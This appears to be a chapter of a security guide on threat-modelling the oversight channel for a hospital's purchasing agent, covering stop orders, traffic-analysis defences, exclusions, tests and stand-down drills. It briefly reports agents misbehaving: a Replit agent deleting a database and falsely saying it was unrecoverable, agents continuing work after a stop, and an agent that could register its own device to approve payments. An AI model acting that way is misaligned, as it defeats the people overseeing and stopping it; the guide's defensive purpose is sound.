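Under a lease, a stop order ends the renewals, and anyone watching the traffic can see the silence. Network outages cause similar silences. In the earlier example, a month's records showed 60 outages of more than 30 seconds, three of which lasted more than five minutes. If the manager also stops the agent once a month for more than five minutes, stops account for only one in 61 silences longer than 30 seconds but one in four longer than five minutes. The phone also sends an explicit stop order, so the observer may see an extra message and a confirmation just before the silence, which an outage would not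 produce. A fraudster who recognized the stop could move the stolen money before the hospital's bank froze it.

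## Deciding whether to hide traffic patterns

The hospital could conceal a stop order by always sending messages of the same size at the same times. This uses bandwidth and delays messages, so many designers leave traffic analysis out of the threat model. They usually argue that the patterns reveal nothing secret, that no likely attacker can see the link, that hiding the patterns would use too much bandwidth or add too much delay, or that another layer already hides them. Each argument may hold for some channels but not others.

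### Secrets and observers

A traffic pattern reveals nothing secret if an outsider could have predicted it without watching. Suppose the finance department publishes a timetable under which the manager reviews the payment list at 9:00 and 16:00 every weekday, and her phone downloads a list of the same size each time. Someone who records her traffic for a month learns only that she kept to the timetable. But if she also downloads an extra list whenever an invoice worries her, a fraudster can see that something has worried her. The designer should compare the traffic on a quiet day with the traffic during an incident, because the pattern reveals a secret if the two would look different.

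The claim that nobody can see the link is strong for a cable inside a locked server room and weak for a phone. The manager's mobile operator can see her traffic, as can the payment service's internet provider and anyone who has broken into a router between them. A dishonest supplier probably can't watch a mobile network, but he can sit in the hospital café and record the size and timing of her phone's encrypted Wi-Fi traffic. The designer should list everyone who could observe the link and consider which of them might profit from it or sell what they see to someone who would.

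### Padding, batching and delay

*Padding* adds meaningless bytes to a message before encryption so that its length doesn't depend on its content. If the phone pads both "approved" and "refused" to 4,096 bytes, an observer can't tell them apart by length, but he can still see when the phone answered and how many answers it sent. The amount of padding has to vary with the message. Jeliński (2022) noticed in *TLS1.3 record padding* that a Java implementation of TLS was adding exactly 16 zero bytes to everything it sent, which used bandwidth and hid nothing. Random amounts work better, but if the phone sends ten copies of the same stop order, the shortest copy gives an observer a good estimate of the true length.

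*Batching* means holding messages until a set time and sending them together. If the payment service sent its approval requests once an hour, an observer could see which hours had requests but not when in the hour the agent made each one. Batching hides more when it combines messages from many users. Mix networks, which relay and shuffle many people's messages, use it to hide which incoming message became which outgoing one. Piotrowska (2021), in *Studying the anonymity trilemma with a discrete-event mix network simulator*, built software to measure how such networks trade anonymity against delay and bandwidth, and the number of users is one of the factors she examines. The hospital's batches would often contain only one message, so batching would hide less there.

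*Random delay* obscures the time of a single message but does little to hide a habit. If the phone added a random delay of up to a minute to each answer, the manager's 45-second answers in the morning and three-second answers in the late afternoon would appear to take about 75 and 33 seconds on average. An average over ten answers is typically off by only five or six seconds, so ten from each period are enough to reveal the change.

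*Constant-rate sending* means sending one message of fixed size at fixed intervals, even when there is nothing to communicate. The sender fills the empty slots with dummy messages, which contain no useful information and hide the sending of real ones (Kuhn, Kitzing and Strufe, 2020, *SoK on Performance Bounds in Anonymous Communication*). The recipient discards the dummy messages after decryption.

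| Method | What it hides | What stays visible | Average added wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding to one size | Length | Number and timing of messages | None |
| Batching every hour | Exact time | Which hours had messages | 30 minutes |
| Random delay of up to a minute | Exact time of one message | Number of messages and average timing | 30 seconds |
| One fixed-size message every 10 seconds | Length, number and timing | The two ends, the schedule and any outage | 5 seconds |

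Constant-rate sending hides the most and, at this interval, delays messages less than batching or random delay. It pays for this with dummy messages.

### What TLS and IPsec leave to the designer

Designers can't rely on encryption software to hide traffic patterns. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current standard, which the IETF published in July 2026, says that TLS has no specific defence against traffic analysis and that the attack is particularly easy when there are only a few possible messages to tell apart. An approval app fits that description well.

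TLS lets an application pad any record, the unit in which TLS encrypts data, up to about 16,000 bytes. The application can also send records that contain only padding, so that periods of silence look like periods of activity. Since TLS encrypts the padding along with the content, an observer can't tell how much of a record is padding. But Rescorla leaves when and how much to pad outside the specification, and suggests that an application with its own padding may do better to use that.

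TLS can hide message lengths only if somebody has chosen a padding policy and the software can carry it out. In March 2026, the TLS code in the Linux kernel did not support padding, according to *net/tls_sw*, a proposed change to Linux (Mallawa, 2026). GnuTLS, an encryption library that many programs use, had no general setting for padding in April 2025, so each application had to request it, according to *enabling padding for TLS 1.3 (RFC-8446 TLS Rev 1.3 spec)* (Ueno, 2025).

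IPsec, which encrypts individual network packets, can do more. Hopps's *Aggregation and Fragmentation Mode for Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*, an IETF standard (RFC 9347), describes a tunnel that sends packets of one size at a constant rate. The sender fills each packet with several small waiting packets or part of a large one, and adds padding only when it runs out of data. An older IPsec method put just one packet in each padded packet. It needed 1,406 bytes of overhead to carry 40 bytes in a 1,500-byte packet, while the newer method needs fewer than two when the tunnel is full. This saves a lot of bandwidth on a busy link between two offices, but on the hospital's oversight channel nearly every byte would be padding under either method.

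Hopps permits the tunnel to run at a strictly constant rate only where the user controls the whole path, because the sender then does not slow down when the network is congested. On a public network the sender has to adapt to congestion, and an observer can see the rate change. Hopps considers this harmless as long as the hidden traffic does not itself affect the congestion, and the hospital's few kilobits a second would be too little to do so.

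The other limit is that a tunnel protects traffic only between its two ends. A tunnel between the hospital's offices and the payment service would not cover the manager's phone when she approved a payment from a taxi. The hospital could rely on IPsec to hide its traffic patterns only if it extended the tunnel to her phone and checked that constant-rate sending was switched on.

### Tor and the anonymity trilemma

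Padding and dummy messages can hide what happens on a link, but the observer still knows who is at each end. Tor, an anonymity network with millions of users, tries to hide that too. It passes each connection through several relays so that no single relay knows both ends. To stay fast, it forwards data promptly, so a burst that enters the network soon comes out at the other side. When Tor's designers described it in 2004, they did not claim to have fully solved attacks that compare the timing at the two ends. Das's talk *Anonymity Trilemma* describes Tor's anonymity as broken against an attacker who can watch the whole network. If the manager approved payments through Tor, an observer of both her phone and the payment service could match the bursts.

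Other designs resist this attacker but add delay, use more bandwidth, or both. Das, Meiser and colleagues proved in *Anonymity Trilemma* (2018) that a protocol can have at most two of strong anonymity, low bandwidth overhead and low delay. Strong anonymity here means that an attacker who watches the entire network has only a negligible chance of working out who sent a message.

Kuhn and colleagues explain the main idea with two suspects and one recipient:

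1. The attacker controls the recipient and watches the links of both suspects. He knows the longest time the network can take to deliver a message.
2. A message arrives, and he checks which suspects sent anything within that time.
3. If only one did, she is the sender.

The innocent suspect protects the guilty one only if she also happened to send something, so the network needs either more dummy messages or a longer delivery time. A simplified calculation shows how these trade off. Let *d* be the chance that she sends a dummy in any one second, and *w* the longest delivery time in seconds. If she sends no real messages, the chance that she sent nothing at all is

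(1 − *d*)ʷ

With *d* at 1% and *w* at 10 seconds, this is about 90%, so the attacker nearly always identifies the sender. To bring it down to 1%, the network could let delivery take up to 460 seconds, or the suspects could send about 37 times as many dummies. *Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma: User Coordination is not enough* (Das, Meiser and colleagues, 2020) later showed that protocols whose users coordinate with one another can beat the original limit, but still face a trade-off between anonymity, delay and dummy traffic.

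The trilemma matters less to the hospital because its attacker already knows that the manager's phone communicates with the payment service. He wants to know what she decided and when. Constant-rate sending on that one link hides both, without needing other users' traffic as cover. Shortening the wait before a message is sent still takes more bandwidth, but the link carries so little data that the hospital can easily provide it.

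Bandwidth would matter more if the hospital had 20 approvers and wanted to hide which one was on duty, so that a fraudster would not know whom to telephone. All 20 phones would then have to keep sending traffic, including those whose owners were asleep. Together they would use about 20 times the bandwidth of one phone.

### What it would cost the hospital

The usual reason for leaving traffic analysis out of a threat model is the overhead of defending against it. Rescorla warns that robust defences will probably slow connections and increase the volume of traffic. In *Encrypting record headers*, a post to the IETF's TLS mailing list, Aaron considered traffic analysis outside the protocol's threat model and could not see how to prevent it without hurting performance. That view is reasonable for a protocol that has to carry video, file downloads and much of the web, but the same reasoning doesn't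 apply to the hospital's approvals.

Suppose the phone and the payment service each send one 4,096-byte message every 10 seconds. Each sends 8,640 messages a day, or about 35 MB. Packet headers and acknowledgements add perhaps 5%. The monthly total for both directions is a little over 2 GB, roughly as much as an hour of high-definition video. The lease already requires a renewal every 10 seconds, so the phone's messages are larger but no more frequent.

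A message that becomes ready at a random moment waits 5 seconds on average for its turn, and at most 10. An approval takes two messages, the request and the answer, so the schedule adds at most 20 seconds to a decision that expires after 15 minutes. The delay to a stop order could leave the agent running for an extra 10 seconds, in which it could spend 17 euros. But the worst case under a 35-second lease is still 58 euros, because the message that carries the stop order replaces the next renewal.

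| One 4,096-byte message every | Data per day in each direction | Longest wait | Most the agent can spend during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 354 MB | 1 second | 2 euros |
| 10 seconds | 35 MB | 10 seconds | 17 euros |
| 60 seconds | 6 MB | 60 seconds | 100 euros |

The one-minute schedule would save very little and not fit a 35-second lease. The one-second schedule might suit an agent that could do much more damage in 10 seconds. The 10-second and one-minute schedules both cost too little for cost alone to justify leaving traffic analysis out of the threat model for a channel like this.

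Hiding traffic patterns takes much more data when reports are streamed. Suppose the hospital wanted the manager to be able to watch the agent's browser live, as video at one megabit a second, and the agent worked for two hours a day in scattered bursts. Sending only the real video would take 900 MB a day. To hide when the agent was working, the hospital would have to send at that rate around the clock, which would take 10.8 GB a day, or more than a terabyte a day for a hundred agents. If some scenes needed five megabits a second, it would have to send at that higher rate all day or let the picture fall behind. Linux developers met a similar problem with fast storage traffic. In the discussion of *net/tls_sw*, one contributor said that padding every record to its maximum size would add far more overhead than random padding.

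The hospital could instead record the video and send it evenly over the following day. This would add little data if the recordings were about the same length every day, but the manager could no longer step in while the agent was working. In this case the designer can reasonably exclude traffic analysis of the video stream from the threat model, as long as approvals and stop orders are sent separately.

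### One format for every message

For the schedule to hide a stop order, a stop order has to look like everything else. The hospital could use a single format:

1. Every 10 seconds, the phone starts a message with its answer to the payment service's latest challenge, a field that either renews the lease or does not, and the number of the latest order.
2. It adds whatever is waiting to go out, with stop orders first, then permission changes and then approvals.
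3. It fills the rest with padding up to 4,096 bytes, encrypts the whole message and sends it. Anything that doesn't fit waits for the next message.
4. The payment service sends messages of the same size on the same schedule, with challenges, acknowledgements, approval requests and pieces of the payment list.

A signed approval is well under 1,000 bytes, so several fit into one message. A daily list of 200 payments at 250 bytes each would need 13 messages and arrive in just over two minutes.

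The messages must continue after the manager stops the agent, since silence would reveal the stop. The phone keeps to its schedule, but the lease field now contains a refusal to renew. The payment service must check that field before renewing the lease. If it renewed the lease whenever a valid message arrived, the messages that hide the stop would keep the agent running.

Uniform messages also make it harder to block a stop order. An attacker who can't tell which message contains the order has to drop all of them, and the lease then runs out. Numbered orders already give some protection against selective blocking, so the hospital would have two defences that fail in different ways.

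The fixed schedule also deals with another leak. Rescorla warns that an observer may be able to learn how much of a record is padding from the time the recipient takes to process it. The observer can't see that time if the payment service always finishes its work by the next scheduled time and replies then.

Other traffic may still reveal the stop, because a halted agent also stops visiting suppliers' websites. The uniform messages would hide little from an observer who can see those connections. They are most useful against someone who can see only the manager's phone, such as the supplier in the café.

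### Drawbacks

The wait is small for the hospital but could matter elsewhere. If an agent controlled machinery and could injure somebody in two seconds, a stop order should be sent immediately, even though an observer might recognise it.

A constant schedule also depends on steady delivery. The observer sees a gap whenever the phone loses its signal or its battery runs out. Phone operating systems often suspend unused apps, and an approval app that kept to its schedule only while it was open would be worse than one with no schedule, because it would show exactly when the manager was looking at it. A small dedicated device on a charger would be more reliable. The app should also collect approval requests from the scheduled messages rather than depend on a separate notification, because a notification that arrives only when a request is waiting would reveal the request.

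A constant schedule also hides information from the hospital's own security staff. They might normally spot a flood of approval requests from a jump in traffic at three in the morning, but a constant schedule hides that jump. The problem is greater with a tunnel that carries all the traffic between two sites, because the constant stream would also hide an intruder copying files from one to the other. The payment service can recover some of this information for the security staff by counting the real messages after decryption and sending them the counts inside the same uniform messages.

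### A public timetable and a private gap

The case for excluding traffic analysis is strongest when an attacker would learn nothing new from watching the traffic. The reviews at 9:00 and 16:00, whose times are published, meet this test if the phone downloads a list of the same size each time and the manager does nothing else over that link. The hospital could record that it excludes traffic analysis for these reviews because their timing is public and their size never changes. It would have to reconsider the exclusion if anyone later added an "urgent review" button.

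A timing pattern that shows when nobody is watching is much more dangerous. Suppose the payment service sends its list every hour, and the manager normally reads it at once. A fraud within the agent's allowance can cost about 6,000 euros before she sees it. But every Thursday afternoon she spends three hours in a meeting, nobody covers for her, and her phone sends nothing. A fraudster who has watched her phone's traffic for a few weeks, even without being able to read the messages, can start just after the meeting begins and take 18,000 euros.

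Constant-rate sending would hide the gap from him on that link, but not from the agent. When the agent requests a payment above its allowance, it can tell how long the manager took to respond by when the request succeeds or fails. A supplier can learn something similar from when his money arrives. The payment service could release all its answers on the hour, which would blur these times but delay urgent orders.

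It would be better to have a second approver cover the meeting, or to have the payment service cut the allowance to zero whenever nobody is on duty. A fraudster who knew about Thursdays would then gain nothing, and the hospital could leave this pattern out of its threat model as long as it kept whichever safeguard it chose in place.

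## Writing the threat model and testing it

A hospital that relies on cover during a manager's Thursday meeting can lose that protection if someone rearranges the rota without knowing what the cover was for. A written threat model records which threats it excludes because of which safeguards, and tests show whether the running system still matches the document.

Ditz and colleagues start with the scope. Besides the diagram and its boundaries, they list *entry points*, where someone can get into the system, the privileges each one requires, and *exit points*, where data can leave. Their general model has only three entry points: the users' login, the overseers' login and the access that superiors have. A real system usually has more. Saul (2026), in slides for a NIST workshop on AI incidents, says teams should also list every identity and key an agent uses, including the tokens that pass authority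 from one agent to another. A forgotten token may keep working after the manager has revoked everything on the diagram.

### The scope statement

The agent, its harness and its computer count as one party, because an attacker who controls one may control all three. The other parties are the payment service, the purchasing manager and her deputy, their phones, the finance director, the wards, the suppliers and the network operators.

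*Boundaries.* The agent can request payments from the payment service but cannot change the service's limits, list of supplier accounts or software. The agent does not control the phones, and IT staff register each one in person. The wards enter their orders in a system that the agent can read but not edit. An instruction from the finance director does not replace a ward's order.

*Entry points.* Attackers could get in through the invoices and web pages the agent reads, the suppliers' logins, the desk that registers phones, and the administrators' login at the payment service.

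The design must withstand a network attacker who also has a supplier's login, an outsider who plants instructions in an invoice, and an agent that controls its own computer. Because auditors will use the approvals as evidence, it must also withstand a manager who wants to hand her approvals to the agent.

*Messages and protection goals.* All messages are encrypted, and the phone and the payment service exchange them in equal sizes on a fixed schedule.

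| Message | Route | What the design promises |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly payment list | Payment service to phone | Signed and numbered, with an alarm if it is ten minutes late |
| Approval | Payment service to phone and back | Covers one exact payment, works once and expires after 15 minutes |
| Agent's question | Agent to phone, through the payment service | Outsiders cannot read or forge it |
| Stop order | Phone to payment service and harness | Only a registered phone can send it, and the allowance ends within about 35 seconds even if it is lost |
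| Permission change | Phone to payment service | Signed and numbered, and a missing number suspends the allowance |

*Exclusions.* The hospital does not promise to prevent the following.

| Exclusion and reason | Worst outcome | Compensating measure | Who accepts it | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals may not arrive. No protocol can force delivery, and the service holds the money. | A ward runs out of an essential item | Two weeks' stock, and standing orders of up to 3,000 euros a day | Director of nursing | An essential item has neither stock nor a standing order |
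| Stop orders may not arrive. No protocol can force delivery, and the lease ends the allowance. | The agent spends another 100 euros | The 35-second lease, with spending counted over the preceding 60 seconds | Finance director | A longer lease, a larger allowance or another way to pay |
| The agent's questions may go missing. It may also never ask. | About 7,000 euros goes to the wrong suppliers | The service pays only listed accounts, and somebody reads each hourly list on arrival | Finance director | The agent gains the right to add accounts |
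| Observers may learn from the live view of the agent's screen. Hiding it would take over 10 GB a day, and it stays on the internal network. | An insider learns when the agent works | Approvals and stop orders travel separately | Head of IT | Anyone watches from outside the building |
| Observers may learn from the agent's visits to suppliers' websites. Hiding them would slow every price check. | A rival learns whose prices the hospital is comparing | People compare prices for large contracts | Finance director | The agent starts to handle large contracts |
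| People may approve without reading. No message format can prevent it. | A fraudster receives one large payment | The service requires a matching ward order and caps the number of waiting requests | Finance director | The manager approves a false request planted as a test |
| Someone may take over the payment service. The channel depends on its checks. | The account it pays from is emptied | That account holds one week's spending | Hospital board | The service moves to new computers or a new operator |

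For the worst outcomes, money counts as lost once the service has paid it. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells software for undoing agents' changes to files and databases, warns in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) that one-way transactions such as bank transfers are harder to reverse.

Whoever accepts a risk should be answerable for the worst outcome and able to pay for a better safeguard. This rules out the designer and is why the director of nursing accepts the risk of late supplies. In practices published in October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA similarly advise organisations to start or resume work with agents only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that after an incident the organisation should document the remaining risk it has accepted.

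The same practices define a *near-miss* as an event that did not become an incident, although an incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable. A near-miss is a good reason to reconsider an exclusion from the threat model. The hospital should count near-misses that outsiders cause as well as those the agent causes by itself. It should also set a date to review its exclusions, since near-misses may go unnoticed.

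### One exclusion, written twice

| Badly worded | Sound rewrite |
|---|---|
| Denial of service is out of scope. | An attacker on the network can block or delay any message between the phone and the payment service. The service then makes no payment above the allowance, and the allowance ends 35 seconds after the service sent the last challenge that the phone answered. The agent can spend at most 100 euros after a stop. Essential goods continue under standing orders. Floods of approval requests, forged stop orders and attacks that lengthen the lease remain in scope. The finance director and the director of nursing have accepted this and review it every six months, or at once if an unanswered request can ever lead to a payment. |

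The short version could mean a cut cable, a single missing stop order or 300 decoy requests, and these have very different consequences. It also gives a tester nothing to check, whereas the rewrite contains two figures, 35 seconds and 100 euros, that an afternoon of testing could prove wrong.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the hospital connects the agent to the manager's email so it can find invoices. The agent can now read her meeting invitations, so a fixed message schedule no longer hides her absences from it. Email is also no longer a useful second path for warnings, because the agent could delete a warning before she saw it.

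The phone is the bigger worry. If the payment service sends an email link to anyone replacing a lost phone, the agent could use the link to register its own device and approve any payment. The approvals now depend on registration in person, which may have seemed excessive before. Blocked approvals and late stop orders can stay on the list of exclusions, since neither of the measures that compensate for them uses email.

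Suppose instead that stopping becomes harmful because the agent now orders the hospital's oxygen. The hospital can no longer exclude lost approvals from its threat model on the grounds that the supplier merely waits. The lease also becomes a risk, because every false stop threatens the supply and an attacker could hurt patients just by blocking the link. The hospital has to add oxygen to its standing orders, make a stop order switch purchasing to them, and find a second path for urgent approvals. Saul recommends working out before an incident what a team can isolate "without breaking production" and what harm doing nothing would cause. Without standing orders, the hospital might have no way to order oxygen except through a compromised agent.

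Approval by default invalidates more of the statement than either of these changes. Suppose a new rule makes the service pay any request under 2,000 euros that nobody answers within an hour. An attacker can then get a payment by blocking a refusal or filling the queue with decoys. The exclusion for lost approvals no longer holds, and the one for stop orders holds only if the service checks the lease before making these payments. The simplest fix is to delete the rule. Better signatures would not help, because these payments don't require a signature.

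If the manager starts working on public Wi-Fi in cafés, the rules against forged and replayed messages still hold, because the hospital already assumed a hostile network. But the threat model can no longer exclude the live view of the agent's screen, because that exclusion relied on the video staying inside the building. A stranger on the same Wi-Fi could tell from the bursts of data when the agent was working. The hospital could switch off the live view outside its own network or send recordings at an even rate. Poor reception might also force it to use a longer lease. Extending the lease from 35 seconds to five minutes would put about 500 euros at risk each time, so the finance director would have to accept a larger possible loss or pay for the stop-only telephone line.

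### Six tests, in order

The hospital should run these tests on a copy of the system with the same software and settings but no real money. Testers place a small computer between the phone and the payment service that can drop or delay messages. They first cut the link to test the lease, because several exclusions depend on the lease and there is little point in testing anything else until it works.

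| Test | What the testers do | What they measure | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cut the link | Disconnect the phone at random moments while the agent is buying | Time and value of each later payment | A payment starts more than 36 seconds after the cut, or the total exceeds 100 euros |
| 2. Drop only stop orders | Drop each message that stops the agent or removes a supplier, and pass the rest | Time until the forbidden payments end | A forbidden payment starts more than 36 seconds after the order |
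| 3. Delay renewals | Hold renewals for up to an hour and release them after a stop | How long the allowance lasts | A stored renewal extends or restores it |
| 4. Replay an old approval | Send a used approval again | Number of payments | More than one |
| 5. Flood the review queue | Send 300 requests from new suppliers, then an urgent genuine one | Her wait for the genuine request, and her answers to planted false ones | The wait exceeds 15 minutes, an unanswered request leads to a payment, or she approves a false one |
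| 6. Classify encrypted traffic | Record 200 stops and 200 ordinary periods, and let a classifier trained on other recordings sort them | Number it sorts correctly | Clearly more than half, or about 220 of the 400 |

Thirty-six seconds allows for the 35-second lease and a clock that runs 1% slow. All the measurements should come from the payment service's log. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the Mitiga executive recommends keeping the receiving system's log out of the agent's reach and treating the agent's account as a claim, not evidence. An agent's account can be wrong, as in a July 2025 case described by IT Brew, when an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted an entrepreneur's database and then told him it was impossible to restore.

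A few clean runs of the first test prove little, because a flaw may appear only when the cut comes at a particular moment. If one cut in ten let the agent overspend, 30 runs would still all come out clean about 4% of the time. The hospital needs about 300 runs to catch, with similar confidence, a flaw that appears once in 100 cuts. If each run takes two minutes, a script could finish them in ten hours.

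In the second test, the testers know which messages contain stop orders, whereas a real attacker would have to guess. The test should be harsher than reality in this way, because otherwise a pass might only mean that the disguise hid the stop orders from the testers.

A payment service may reject an approval replayed a minute later but accept it after a restart, if it keeps its list of used random values in temporary memory. Testers should therefore repeat the replay after a restart and on any second copy of the service.

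Testing the flood takes more preparation because it involves a person. The service must refuse to pay the planted false requests even if the manager approves them. She should know that the hospital plants such requests from time to time, but not when. Even if she refuses all of the first 20, she might still approve as many as 14% in the long run, so the hospital should keep planting them.

For the traffic test, the phone should spend part of the time locked in a pocket, because its operating system is most likely to interrupt the message schedule then. Before training a classifier, the testers can compare message lengths and the gaps between messages in a spreadsheet. If the stop messages stand out, the design has already failed. A classifier that does no better than guessing is reassuring, but a better one might still detect the stop messages.

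Scripted tests find only the failures that somebody thought of, and software keeps changing after the first threat model. Ditz and colleagues therefore recommend continuous *red teaming*, in which an independent group behaves as real attackers would. The Vanguard USA reports that the October practices let AI systems take part only when an action outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems.

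### The stand-down drill

The six tests may miss work that the agent has already handed to another program. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, so the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or can still be stopped. The software that runs agents can add to the problem, because a feature that lets a task continue after a crash may also let it continue after a stop order. Diagrid's *How do I safely terminate a misbehaving production AI agent?*, a page from a company that sells such software, cautions that stopping an agent by hand does not override the platform's safeguards for work already in progress.

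Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, an opinion piece from November 2026, proposes a *stand-down drill*. The organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer access any system and are no longer doing anything. It does this while the agents are working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what several do together. Tsipursky sets out a similar procedure. At the hospital it might run as follows:

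1. A test agent receives a batch of simulated orders. One payment is waiting for approval, another is due in an hour, and a weekly order starts on Monday. A second agent is reordering gloves, and a message to a supplier is waiting to go out.
2. Halfway through the batch, the manager withdraws permission.
3. Somebody who does not run the agents checks the payment service's log and the outgoing messages, and tries every credential that either agent held.
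4. The checker moves the test system's clock past Monday, so that the weekly order comes due.
5. The drill fails if either agent can still start anything after the lease ends, if queued work goes ahead, if a credential still works, or if the log does not show what happened to each task.

The fourth step matters because a check ten minutes after the stop would not reveal next week's payment. Tsipursky also warns against accepting a green light on a dashboard as proof. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose screen confirms a suspension while a delegated agent keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service. The article's test is whether people can stop the unauthorised action within the time the mission requires, which for the hospital is the 36 seconds.

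ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May discussed how an agent with access to several connected services could continue operating after its host was isolated. The workshop report identifies credential revocation as needing more attention. Gulf News reports that, under the UK cyber security centre's August guidance, emergency controls may also have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

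The test agent should have instructions to keep trying to act after the stop. An agent that obeys would pass the drill even if all its credentials still worked, and the next agent might not obey.

There is hardly any evidence yet that such drills reduce harm. Both opinion pieces argue for the drill, but neither reports results from one. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends that staff talk through their emergency procedures every quarter and carry them out in full twice a year. It claims that full drills catch everything the discussions miss, but gives no figures. Its guidance is about people taking over when agents fail, so it is more useful for practising manual purchasing than for proving that an agent has stopped.

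Real incidents are slightly more informative. According to Eurasia Review, the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during an evaluation on 28 July 2026, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. In OpenAI's September incident, staff expected an automatic stop that did not happen. A drill might have revealed this failure beforehand, but neither case shows whether practice makes a stop more likely to work.

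Even so, a drill is worth the hospital's time because it shows directly whether this version of the system stopped when told to. The result may change with the next update, so the hospital should repeat the drill after every significant change. After an incident, the hospital should also replay it to check that the strengthened controls would have caught it, as recommended in the October practices reported by National Law Review.

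### Signs of bad scoping

A reviewer who inherits an existing design can look for these signs before running any tests:

- Nobody has ever pressed the stop button with the network down.
- The only stop control is in the agent's own interface. A community post on the site of ServiceNow, which sells workplace software, advises users to try the product's cancel option first, but gives administrators a separate procedure for when it does not work.
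- The exclusions name whole categories, such as "denial of service" or "metadata", without naming a message.
- A compensating measure needs the blocked message to arrive. An alarm that the payment service sends over the link it is monitoring has this fault.
- The design excludes both floods of requests and people who approve without reading, although one can cause the other.
- Another team is supposed to handle an attack, and that team has never heard of it.
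- Staff disagree about what happens when nobody answers a request.
- The accepted risks have no names beside them, or only the designer's.
- The agent has gained a tool, a mailbox or a second agent since anyone last changed the document.

Credentials need a separate check, because a credential can be recorded as revoked and still work. In a self-assessment, SANS, a security training organisation, asks readers how long their organisation would need to replace every credential, human and non-human, and when it last actually did so. SANS also suggests picking a service account at random and timing how long it takes to find out what the account can reach and what it has done in the past 90 days. If the hospital needs two days to find this out about its purchasing agent, the manager cannot know that her stop order covers everything the agent can do.
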